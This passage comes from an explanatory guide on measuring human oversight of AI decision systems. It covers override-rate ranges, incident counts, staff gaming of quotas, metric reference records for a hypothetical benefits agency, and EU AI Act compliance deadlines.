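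Neither figure adequately describes a catastrophe. Suppose the benefits agency makes 120,000 decisions a year and records 60 incidents in the first year, each affecting one household. In the second year it records 30, but one of them is a software fault that stops payments to 8,000 households for a month. The rate falls from 5 to 2.5 incidents per 10,000 decisions, while the number of households harmed rises from 60 to 8,029. The agency should describe the fault separately and say how many households it affected, however low the rate is. A year without such a fault is only weak reassurance because, by the rule of three, zero faults in 120,000 decisions is consistent with an average of up to three a year.

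## Setting thresholds and deciding what to do when a metric moves

4Spot Consulting's *How to Measure Human Oversight in AI-Powered Recruiting* (2026) describes an override rate of 10% to 30% as healthy for most recruiting tools. It recommends coaching when the rate is below 5%, and retraining or replacing the model when the rate is above 40%. The firm gives no data to support these limits.

Some public bodies have limits too. In Massachusetts prisons, staff use a points system to assign each prisoner a security level, and they can override the result. Discretionary overrides should affect 5% to 15% of prisoners, according to the Massachusetts Department of Correction's *Objective Point Base Classification Report* (2023). The rate at the end of 2022 was 11% (7% to higher security and 4% to lower). The department doesn't explain why it chose 5% and 15%. Under *37 Tex. Admin. Code § 271.7*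 (1996), annual jail audits in Texas must check that "the override rate is acceptable", but the rule contains no number.

### The case for and against a fixed limit

A fixed limit is simple, and outsiders can enforce it. If an organisation sets it in advance, a manager can't argue for a more convenient one after seeing a bad result. An organisation can also justify a limit close to zero without knowing much about its software. If staff override none of 3,000 recommendations, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on their long-run override rate. Even if the software is wrong only 1% of the time, they are probably catching at most a tenth of its errors, which is reason enough to ask how they review files.

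Limits further from zero are harder to defend, because overrides can be harmful even when their rate looks ordinary. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under US federal supervision after a conviction. A points-based tool rated each person's risk of reoffending, and probation officers changed 10.6% of the ratings, nearly always upwards. Some changes followed a policy, such as stricter supervision for people convicted of sex offences, and others were at the officer's discretion.

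The researchers used the area under the curve (AUC) to test how well the ratings predicted arrest within two years. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested had a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table covers only people whose ratings an officer changed.

| Reason for override | Share of all ratings | AUC before override | AUC after override |
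|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 4.8% | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Other policies | 0.7% | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 5.1% | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| **All** | **10.6%** | **0.67** | **0.56** |

The sex offence policy and officers' discretion changed similar shares of ratings, but the policy worsened the predictions far more. Cohen and colleagues also cite Canadian studies in which predictions worsened after staff overrode 6.5% of ratings in one group and 74% in another. The 6.5% rate would have fallen within an acceptable range of 5% to 15%.

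The federal results may make the overrides look worse than they were. A higher rating brought closer supervision, which could have prevented some arrests. Cohen and colleagues play down this possibility because 15.0% of the group were arrested whichever set of ratings they used, but that total could not have differed because both sets describe the same people. Officers may also have cared more about rare, serious offences than about arrests of any kind.

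Very high override rates are also a concern, because in the EDPS's view a system that needs frequent intervention isn't ready for use. That view seems to fit the case of 688 New Mexico prisoners described in *Snapshot Analysis of the New Mexico Corrections Department's Prison Population*. Of these, 447 scored at the lowest security level, but only 30 people were placed there. At least 417 people, or 61% of the group, were therefore placed at a higher level than their score indicated.

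Overrides can also have causes outside the scoring system. Hamilton and Kigerl (2016) found extensive overrides in Nebraska's prison classification, but they also found that some overrides were mandatory and that bed availability drove placements, a constraint that better scoring would not have removed.

### Calculating an expected range

An organisation that has measured its AI error rate can calculate what override rate to expect. Suppose the benefits agency has improved its software, and a panel finds 20 errors in 500 random recommendations, or 4%. The agency wants staff to catch 90% of errors and is prepared to tolerate false overrides of 1% of correct recommendations. The equation for the override rate then gives:

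0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.01 = 0.0456, or 4.56%

Staff could also do better than either standard. If they caught exactly 90% of errors and made no false overrides, the override rate would be 3.6%. If they caught every error and reached the 1% limit on false overrides, it would be 4.96%. Any team that meets both standards will have an override rate between those two figures, and the range changes with the AI error rate.

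| AI error rate | Expected override rate | Range for teams that meet both standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.89% | 0.90% to 1.99% |
| 4% | 4.56% | 3.60% to 4.96% |
| 10% | 9.90% | 9.00% to 10.90% |
| 20% | 18.80% | 18.00% to 20.80% |

If the AI's error rate were 4%, a rule that sent every team with an override rate below 5% for coaching would include all the teams that met the agency's standards. If the error rate were 20%, the same rule would not send a team with a 6% override rate, although that team could be catching at most 30% of the errors.

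The agency should widen the range to allow for uncertainty. Its panel checked only 500 cases, so the 95% interval for the AI error rate runs from about 2.6% to 6.1%. Applying the same standards at both ends gives an override rate of 2.3% to 7.0%. Individual results also vary by chance. A caseworker with a long-run override rate of 4.56% who reviewed 500 files a month would usually record between 14 and 32 overrides, or 2.8% to 6.4%.

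The standards must also be achievable. Catching 90% of errors with 1% false overrides requires a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.6, but the original agency's staff had 2.7. If those staff caught 90% of errors only by objecting more readily, they would also override about 7% of correct recommendations, assuming the usual normal distributions. With a 4% AI error rate, about 740 of every 10,000 applicants would then receive a wrong decision, compared with 400 if the agency always followed the software. The agency would need to give staff better information or more time before it could hold them to the 90% target.

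### What a rate inside the range can certify

If the override rate is outside the range, something is wrong with the review, the estimated error rate or the count. A review can also fail while its rate stays within the range. For example, a team that met both standards exactly would make 456 overrides per 10,000 recommendations and leave 136 wrong decisions, while a team that ignored the files and overrode 456 recommendations at random would leave about 820 wrong decisions. Because their override rates are the same, the teams can be distinguished only by the accuracy tests described earlier.

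Two recent publications warn against relying on the override rate alone. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, point out that a nurse may override an alert because it is a duplicate, arrives at the wrong moment or concerns a known exception. They recommend that hospitals also monitor how many alerts staff receive, whether staff can act on them, how quickly they respond, why they override and what happens to patients. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, argues that a high rate of corrections doesn't necessarily mean good oversight. She wants organisations to examine review time, training and reasons for rejection, and to read individual cases. Neither publication contains new data on override rates, but their advice is consistent with the arithmetic.

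Green (2022) raises a more fundamental objection in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which examines 41 policy documents that require or recommend human oversight. Some of the guidance warns that if people agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat its decisions as solely automated. Organisations therefore have a reason to want some overrides on record. Green argues that these overrides create an appearance of quality control without fixing the algorithm, because people often override in harmful ways. If officials don't trust an algorithm without a significant number of overrides, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

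Green's argument is strongest against an organisation that offers an override rate as proof of safety, and weaker where measurements show that reviewers remove more errors than they add. Green himself cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. He proposes requiring agencies to publish evidence that their form of oversight works, and to obtain public approval, before they use an algorithm. That evidence could come from a panel audit but not from an override log. Even good audit results would not settle whether the agency should use an algorithm for the decision at all.

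### Diagnosing a change

When a metric leaves its expected range, managers who correct the staff first may overlook differences in the work. A recruiter who never overrides while colleagues average 20%, for example, may handle easier vacancies, though 4Spot Consulting calls this pattern "a coaching issue, not a technology issue".

Green describes a case in which Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer, even though the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors more responsible, because the chief chose to use the system and the vendors chose to supply it. The EDPS similarly wants failures to lead to an analysis of root causes instead of a search for scapegoats.

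For each of five patterns, the table lists the main explanations, a check that could tell them apart, and an action to take during the check.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | Next check | Interim action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate falls, and so does time per case | Staff are rushing; cases have become easier; the software has improved | Have a panel check a random sample of accepted recommendations | Limit the number of files per shift and postpone the least urgent |
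| Override rate rises after a model update | The new model makes more errors; staff distrust it; staff don't know a rule it applies | Run both versions on the same past cases and read the reasons for overrides | Have a second person check overrides, and restore the old version where errors could cause serious harm |
| Incidents rise while use stays flat | The system is causing more harm; detection has improved; the definition has widened | Separate incidents by source, definition and the date they happened | Put right the known cases and suspend any function linked to serious harm |
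| No incidents and no reports of any kind | The system is safe; people don't know how to report; they are afraid to; the reporting channel is broken | Send a test report and check a random sample of closed cases | Report the number of incidents as unknown and contact some of the people affected |
| Overrides are frequent and nearly all in one direction | The software is biased; a policy requires the overrides; places are short; staff are too cautious | Separate compulsory overrides from discretionary ones and compare them with available places | Stop showing recommendations for the affected group |

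An interim action should protect people if the worst plausible explanation is true, and be easy to reverse if it isn't. For instance, postponing some files delays payments, so the agency should start with files where a delay does little harm.

The checks matter because similar figures can call for different remedies. Suppose the original agency's override rate rises from 5% to 8% after an update. If staff are as accurate as before, the AI error rate must have risen from 6% to about 10.6%, and roughly 450 applicants a month now receive a wrong decision. If the error rate is still 6% and staff catch the same share of errors, all the extra overrides reverse correct AI outputs, and wrong decisions rise to 600 a month. Restoring the old model would help in the first case, but in the second, staff need to learn when to trust the new one. The EDPS recommends reassessing human oversight after every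 update, since a change in the system's logic can make earlier staff training obsolete.

A lack of reports can be as informative as a rise in them. Ahn notes that people may not complain because they fear the consequences or don't know the procedure. If a panel estimates that 300 applicants received a wrong decision last month and the agency received no reports, the chance that a wrong decision leads to a report is probably below 1%. The agency should then repair its reporting channel before it publishes a count of zero.

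Some alarms will be false. If an agency compares ten independent measures with 95% ranges each month, at least one will fall outside its range by chance in about 40% of months. The agency could wait for a second month of data before making costly changes, provided nobody is at risk of serious harm in the meantime.

### When staff work to the number

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target. 4Spot Consulting recommends tying oversight measures to performance goals, such as by including the share of AI outputs a recruiter reviewed in their quarterly appraisal. The firm also warns that software may log a review whenever a recruiter opens a profile. A recruiter with a target could therefore meet it by opening profiles without reviewing the AI outputs.

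Australia's Robodebt scheme is a documented case of targets undermining review, though its targets were for the number of debt notices, not overrides. There is little direct evidence on how reviewers respond to an override quota, but a quota would create a similar incentive to meet the target without properly reviewing the cases.

Suppose the benefits agency requires each caseworker to override 5% of recommendations. A caseworker with 2,000 files finds good reasons to override 60, which is 40 short of the quota. The caseworker could make up the difference by moving the start date of 40 payments by one day. These edits would count as overrides under the agency's definition, so the rate would rise from 3% to 5% without helping anyone. The agency could detect this by reporting how many overrides change the outcome and how much each one changes the amount paid.

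Teams can also reduce an incident count by changing labels. If a team records 24 incidents and reclassifies 10 as "service complaints", its count falls by 42% with no reduction in harm. The agency should publish the total across all categories and have someone outside the team approve each reclassification.

It is safer to use the override rate to decide where to look and keep it out of pay and promotion decisions. A random panel check is harder to game because caseworkers don't know which files the panel will choose.

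### Costs and excuses

Critics can fairly object that context measures take too much staff time. The audit of 300 cases described earlier, with three people deciding each case, would take more than 210 hours. The agency's five caseworkers have 1,800 hours for reviews in a quarter, so a quarterly audit would take the equivalent of 12% of that time. Using one assessor per case would cut this to about 4%, but the reference decisions would be less reliable. The EDPS accepts lighter oversight for lower-risk systems, so an organisation whose software only sorts incoming post might reasonably audit once a year.

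Collecting context also makes work for reviewers. Xie and colleagues recommend that hospitals keep a field in their records only if it has a named clinical purpose. A similar test would help here: if no possible value of a context measure would change what the organisation does, it should stop collecting it. For the benefits agency, a minimum set might be:

- overrides and the number of recommendations staff could have overridden, separately for approvals and refusals
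- minutes available per case
- incidents and complaints by source, with the number of decisions
- dates of changes to software, rules and staffing
- a regular panel check of accepted and overridden recommendations

Most of these figures should already be in the agency's systems. The panel check is expensive, but it is the only one that measures accuracy.

The other objection is that context gives managers an excuse for any bad figure. A manager can cite easier cases when the team's override rate drops and harder cases when it rises. Fixing the set of measures in advance makes this harder, because the manager can't look for a favourable figure afterwards. In her framework for assessing AI systems, Ahn wants assessors not to mark a requirement as satisfied when they lack the data to judge it. The agency could apply the same rule to its managers, so that a missing panel check counts against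 the team.

A panel should test each explanation for a change in a metric. If a manager credits better software for a fall in the override rate, the panel can check whether the AI error rate has fallen too.

Agreeing on actions before the data arrive leaves less room for argument. 4Spot Consulting warns that limits set after the event produce "self-serving results". For example, with the improved software and its 4% error rate, the agency could agree in advance that if the override rate falls below 2.3%, a panel will check 200 accepted recommendations within two weeks. If the panel finds four or more errors, the agency would reduce each caseworker's quota until a further check is satisfactory.

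The agency can calculate how well such a rule would work. If staff really catch 90% of errors and wrongly override 1% of correct recommendations, the panel has about a 1% chance of finding four or more errors. If they catch 40%, the chance is a little over 70%, and if they catch 10%, it is about 93%. With a larger sample, the agency would miss fewer failures, but the review would cost more.

Somebody should also read a few cases in full every month, even when the figures are normal. In the federal probation study, officers' most common reason for a discretionary override was substance abuse, cited in 25.1% of those with a recorded reason. The risk tool already took substance abuse into account, so some officers may have counted it twice. The override rate could not have revealed this, but someone reading the officers' reasons might have noticed it. Reading a few cases can uncover a problem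 but can't show how common it is. If a manager reads 20 random files and finds nothing wrong, a problem could still affect as many as 14% of cases.

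## Writing down the context that must accompany each metric

Suppose an official joins the benefits agency next year and finds an old report that gives an override rate of 5%. The people who calculated it have left. The official can't tell whether the rate included changes to the amount of a payment, whether the agency introduced a new model that month, or whether anyone checked the recommendations that staff accepted. A good metric record would let the official work out what the figure does and doesn't mean and whether it can be compared with last quarter's.

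According to FANTA's *Performance Indicator Reference Sheets* (2017), training slides from a US-funded nutrition project, anyone should be able to use the record to derive the metric's value. The agency could test this by giving the record and the raw log to an employee from another team. If that employee counts 560 overrides and the published figure is 500, the definition is incomplete.

### The fields and the reasons for them

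Aid agencies, security teams and publishers of statistics already keep such records. Most of the fields in their templates also apply to human review of AI, though nobody designed the templates for that purpose.

A record should start with the decision the metric informs. The software measurement standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939 (2017) calls this the "information need" and warns against measuring purely to accumulate data. The benefits agency might use its override rate to decide when to order an extra panel check. If nobody can name a decision, the agency can probably drop the metric.

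The next items to write down are the numerator, the denominator, and what each includes and excludes. USAID's *Performance Indicator Reference Sheet (PIRS)* (2022), a mandatory template from the US aid agency that the government closed in 2025, required staff to describe both parts of any percentage and to define vague words such as "effective" and "quality". In AI oversight, "reviewed" and "incident" need definitions too. USAID also required all activities that collected data on the same indicator to use the same definition. If one benefits office counts a changed benefit amount as an override and another doesn't, combining their totals gives a meaningless rate.

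The record should name the data source and its known gaps. Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024) warn in *Measurement Guide for Information Security, Volume 1*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that an incident database is suspect if only a few parts of the organisation report to it, or if they report inconsistently. The security measurement standard ISO/IEC 27004 (2016) also raises the question of whether the data come from before or after someone dealt with the problem. For example, if a caseworker reverses a wrongful refusal on the same day, the record should state whether the agency counts it as an incident.

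Each metric's record should have a separate field for context measures. The USAID Learning Lab recommended a separate reference sheet for context indicators, but required one only for performance indicators. Making context optional may suit an aid programme whose results make some sense alone, such as the number of wells it dug. An override rate has no clear meaning without the AI error rate and the catch rate, so its record should require both.

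USAID asked staff to explain why each breakdown was necessary, which helps to keep the list short. The agency separates approvals from refusals because a family can lose its home through a wrongful refusal.

The record should also give the metric's uncertainty, its expected range and the action managers have agreed to take if it falls outside that range. Schroeder and colleagues suggest confidence intervals for the uncertainty, and the previous section explained how to set the range. Standard 15939 groups these fields as "decision criteria", which can either trigger action or describe how much confidence a result deserves.

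The NIST and USAID templates have no field for known misreadings, although USAID required staff to list data limitations. Listing a limitation, such as "the panel checked only 200 accepted cases", is different from recording that a hurried reader of the override rate will wrongly conclude that "the AI is wrong 5% of the time". Recording the misreading helps whoever has to answer questions from a journalist or a board member.

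Each metric should have an owner and an independent checker. Schroeder and colleagues recommend that different people collect the data and own the information where possible, to avoid a conflict of interest. ISO/IEC 27004 lists seven roles, including a reviewer who checks that the measure suits its purpose, but allows an organisation to combine some or all of them, as a small charity may have to. The benefits agency has an internal auditor, so its head of casework shouldn't check the casework figures. USAID preferred to record job titles rather than names, which keeps the record accurate when people leave.

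The last field is a dated history. USAID wanted the details, date and justification of every important change to an indicator, and the date of the sheet's latest revision. Standard 27004 warns that results are not generally comparable after a change of method, and suggests running the old and new methods in parallel. For AI, the history also has to include changes such as a new model, a new income limit or a higher quota, which can change the override rate even when its definition stays the same.

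Metric records also need a routine that keeps them in use. The AI management standard 42001 (ISO/IEC, 2023) provides one in its clauses on monitoring, internal audit and management review. ISO's management standards share a structure and much of their wording, so an organisation that already documents its security metrics can extend the same routine to AI. These standards are voluntary. ISO (2016) lists 27004 as due for revision, with a draft of the next edition under way.

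The template in *Keeping an Eye on AI* describes the whole system of oversight, which a metric record doesn't. It covers the task, the people, their authority, the signals they receive and the procedures for intervening. When the researchers applied it to a hiring system, they found a possible gap in responsibility between two official overseers. The agency could complete such a template once, refer to it in each metric record and update it when the arrangements change.

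### A public figure with its limits attached

Statistical offices publish notes, called metadata, with their figures. The notes usually cover definitions, sources, revisions and breaks in series, where a change of method makes earlier and later figures hard to compare.

Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026) applies this practice to AI. Its figures come from the AI Incident Database by way of Stanford's annual AI Index. It defines an incident as a case where an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, and explains that human editors review the entries using public sources. It warns that the count is probably too low, especially for regions with less media coverage, and that figures for past years may change. It also names the original producer, describes Our World in Data's own processing as minor and gives the date the data was retrieved.

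A reader can learn from these notes that the count covers only reported incidents, and that the 2024 and 2025 figures should come from the same edition because the database keeps adding older cases. The notes include no measure of exposure, and they give the likely direction of the undercount but not its size.

The definition also shows why a history field matters. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), the previous edition, described the same database as tracking "cases of ethical misuse of AI". A self-driving car that narrowly misses a cyclist fits the 2026 description but hardly counts as ethical misuse. Probably only the description changed, not the database's rules, but neither edition has a dated note to confirm this.

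### Two complete records

The benefits agency's record for its October 2026 override rate might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision it informs | Whether to order an extra panel check. Managers don't use it for pay or appraisals |
| Value | 5.0% |
| Numerator | 500 recommendations where the caseworker decided the opposite |
| Denominator | 10,000 recommendations that a caseworker could have changed |
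| Included | Files that a caseworker reopened and reversed before the first payment |
| Excluded | Changes to the amount alone, responses to warnings, and tribunal decisions |
| Source and known gaps | Case-management log. It misses cases where a caseworker edited the inputs and then accepted a new recommendation |
| Required context measures | AI error rate about 5.9%; catch rate about 68%; false-override rate about 1.1%; 3.6 minutes available per case |
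| Breakdowns | Approvals 2% (140 of 7,000); refusals 12% (360 of 3,000). Simple cases 2% (180 of 9,000); complex cases 32% (320 of 1,000) |
| Uncertainty | 95% intervals: override rate 4.6% to 5.4%; catch rate roughly 46% to 84% |
| Expected range and agreed action | 3% to 11%. Outside this range, a panel checks 200 more accepted recommendations within two weeks |
| Known misreadings | "The AI is wrong 5% of the time." "Staff agree with the other 95%." "A rate inside the range proves that review works" |
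| Owner | Head of casework |
| Independent checker | Internal auditor, who recalculated the rate from the log on 9 November |
| History | 1 July: new income limits. 14 September: new model. 1 October: reopened files began to count as overrides |
| Comparability | September's rate was 4.7% under the old definition and 4.9% under the new one, so use 4.9%. Earlier months also differ in model and income limits |

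The three accuracy figures come from a panel check of 200 accepted and 100 overridden recommendations. The panel found four AI errors among the accepted cases and judged 80 of the overrides correct. Applying these rates to the whole month gives about 190 errors that staff missed and about 400 that they caught.

Managers agreed the expected range in September. They assumed an AI error rate between 5% and 9%, and wanted staff to catch at least 60% of errors and wrongly override no more than 2% of correct recommendations. Together, these figures give an override rate of 3% to about 11%. A range this wide will reveal only large problems, so the record also includes a warning not to treat it as proof.

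The incident record uses the earlier example in which the agency's monthly count doubled from 12 to 24.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision it informs | Which cases to put right, and whether to suspend part of the system |
| Value | 19 incidents per 10,000 decisions (provisional) |
| Numerator | 19 events in which the use of the AI system harmed an applicant |
| Denominator | 10,000 decisions that took effect in October |
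| Included | Incidents from October decisions that the agency had discovered by 30 November |
| Excluded | Near misses (5, which the agency reports separately) and complaints unrelated to the system |
| Source and known gaps | Reports from staff and applicants; tax records. The tax check covers only income, and two offices have never filed a report |
| Required context measures | 23 households affected. The panel estimates about 290 wrong decisions, so the log contains about 8% of them |
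| Breakdowns | Reports 9; tax check 10. Payment delayed by less than a week for 15 households, by a week to a month for 6, and by more than a month for 2. Nobody lost a home |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval of 11 to 30 incidents from chance alone. Late reports may raise the count until the end of January |
| Expected range and agreed action | 6 to 19 incidents from reports; no range yet for the tax check. Above the range, look for a common cause. Below it, send a test report. If anyone loses a home or one fault affects more than 10 households, suspend the function that day |
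| Known misreadings | "The AI became more harmful in October." "Only 23 households received a wrong decision" |
| Owner | Head of applicant services |
| Independent checker | Internal auditor, who compared the log with a sample of complaints on 2 December |
| History | 14 September: new model. 1 October: the tax check began, and the agency started to record near misses |
| Comparability | Compare only the 9 reported incidents with September's 12. Even this is rough, because the tax check may have found some incidents before anyone could report them |

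The 290 wrong decisions are the 190 errors staff missed plus the 100 correct recommendations they reversed. The estimate is imprecise because the panel found only four missed errors, so the log could contain from about 4% to 13% of the wrong decisions.

Filling in these tables takes time, but most of the entries stay the same from month to month. Staff mainly need to update the values, add to the history and check that the list of known gaps is still correct. USAID required a completed sheet within three months of the start of data collection, and preferably before it started. For AI metrics, it is better to complete the sheet before collection starts, because a manager who has already seen the results can choose the definition that makes them look best.

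### One line for the board

Few board members will read a table with 16 rows. Schroeder and colleagues warn that reporting a measure without proper context can lead to indecision or unintended consequences. They suggest that reports include the risk that a measure indicates, whether the organisation considers it acceptable and what decision it might require. Each metric could fit on one line, followed by a sentence of interpretation:

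- Override rate 5.0% (500 of 10,000; September 4.9%); refusals 12%, approvals 2%; AI error rate about 6%; catch rate about 68% (46% to 84%); false-override rate about 1%; 3.6 minutes per case. *Review roughly halved the number of wrong decisions, but about 290 applicants still received one, and we need a larger panel check to know how many errors staff miss.*
- Incidents 19 per 10,000 decisions, provisional (23 households); 9 from reports (September 12), 10 from the new tax check; 5 near misses; log contains about 8% of estimated wrong decisions. *The total rose because we started to look for incidents in tax records, so it doesn't show that the system became more harmful.*

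If the first line were reduced to a slide that reads "5% override rate", version B of the agency, whose reviewers leave 1,700 applicants with a wrong decision each month, could present the same slide. So could version C, whose reviewers make good software worse. A board member who sees only that figure can only ask whether 5% is normal. With the full line, they can ask why staff overturn refusals six times as often as approvals, or whether the agency should pay for a larger panel check.

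Standard 15939 uses the term "information product" for one or more indicators together with the interpretation that meets an information need. By that definition, a rate reported without interpretation is incomplete.

### What the law requires

Much of the information for these records will come from complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems that help public authorities decide who is eligible for benefits, so an agency in the EU would normally have to comply. Under the Act, companies that develop such systems are "providers", and organisations that use them are "deployers".

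| Duty | Who must comply | Use in a metric record |
|---|---|---|
| The system must be able to log events automatically (Article 12) | Provider | Source for numerators and denominators |
| People must be able to oversee the system and override its output (Article 14) | Provider, through the design | Shows which outputs a reviewer could have changed |
| Overseers need competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Deployer | Context for a low override rate |
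| Monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months (Article 26) | Deployer | Source for trends and later checks |
| Collect and review experience from the system's use (Article 72) | Provider | Reason to share override and incident data with the provider |

None of these duties requires an organisation to calculate an override rate, let alone publish its context. An agency could comply with the logging rules and still show its board a 5% override rate with no context. The six-month minimum can also be too short. If the agency changes its definition of an override in October and has deleted the logs from before April, it can't recalculate last year's rate. Data protection law limits how long it can keep personal details, but it could keep monthly totals for each type of override, which would let it recalculate the rate under most alternative definitions.

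As of December 2026, the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July, cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for benefits or recruitment, has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

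Cooley also lists 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, Article 111(2) set that deadline for systems already in use when the high-risk rules took effect. If the benefits agency installs a new system in 2028, it shouldn't assume that it has until 2030 to comply.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain the logging and oversight requirements and the duties of deployers. Post-market monitoring is in a later chapter, but it will probably have little practical effect until those sections apply, because it covers high-risk systems and the delayed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) still defines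 post-market monitoring as the provider's job, so a deployer can't rely on it for figures about its own reviewers.

The GDPR already restricts solely automated decisions, so an organisation that claims to have meaningful human review needs evidence of it. In the UK, the ICO expects organisations to document their testing criteria, sampling method and accuracy targets in a test plan, which overlaps with the definition, uncertainty and expected-range fields of a metric record. It also expects them to report the results to senior management and give reviewers a manageable caseload, which makes minutes per case a useful context measure. Recording these details is a way to meet the ICO's expectations, not a separate legal duty. The ICO's toolkit still cites Article 22 of the UK GDPR, which the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced with new provisions, so British organisations should check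 the current wording before quoting the toolkit in a record.

### How records fail

Copying is the most common way for a record to go wrong. For example, when the agency buys a second system that flags possible fraud, a busy analyst might copy the override record and change only the title. The denominator would still refer to approvals and refusals, which the new system doesn't produce. Guidance about records can contain copying errors too. The table of instructions in USAID's document lists four of its fields twice, which causes trouble if somebody updates one copy and forgets the other. The auditor can catch most copying errors by recalculating the metric from the record once a year and questioning any "known gaps" entry that hasn't changed since the agency introduced a new data source.

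The team that installs a model or changes a policy should have to add a line to the history before the change goes live, so that the analyst doesn't need to reconstruct it later. Suppose the override rate falls from 5% in October 2026 to 3% in October 2027. If nobody wrote down that a new model was installed in March and that a new screen hid the payslips in May, the agency will struggle to explain the fall, because staff will remember some of the changes but not the dates.

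Context can also be lost when people reuse a metric. An analyst writes the rate and its context on one line, a manager shortens the line to fit a chart, and a press officer quotes the chart. The public then hears that "humans correct 5% of AI decisions", which is wrong because a fifth of the overrides replaced a correct recommendation. The agency can make this less likely by putting the context in the chart's title, where it is harder to crop, and by setting up its reporting software so that nobody can export the rate without the rest of the line.

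People who know that a figure is misleading sometimes lack the power to stop its use. Suppose a software fault deletes half of November's override entries, so the override rate appears to be 2.5%, and a slide for the board credits the new model with the improvement. The independent auditor objects but has no authority over the slide, which belongs to the head of casework, and can only write a note that the board may never see. Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri (2024) warn in *Measurement Guide for Information Security, Volume 2* that a measurement programme can fail under organisational and budget pressure unless people who control resources actively support it.

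The agency should give the auditor written authority to withhold a figure. Managers may press the auditor to use this authority on embarrassing results. To prevent that, the report could keep the metric's usual line and print "withheld" in place of the number, with the reason and the date by which the agency expects to correct it. This authority should not cover legally required reports or the underlying data. For November, the board would read that the agency had lost half of its override entries, which is more useful than a rate of 2.5%.
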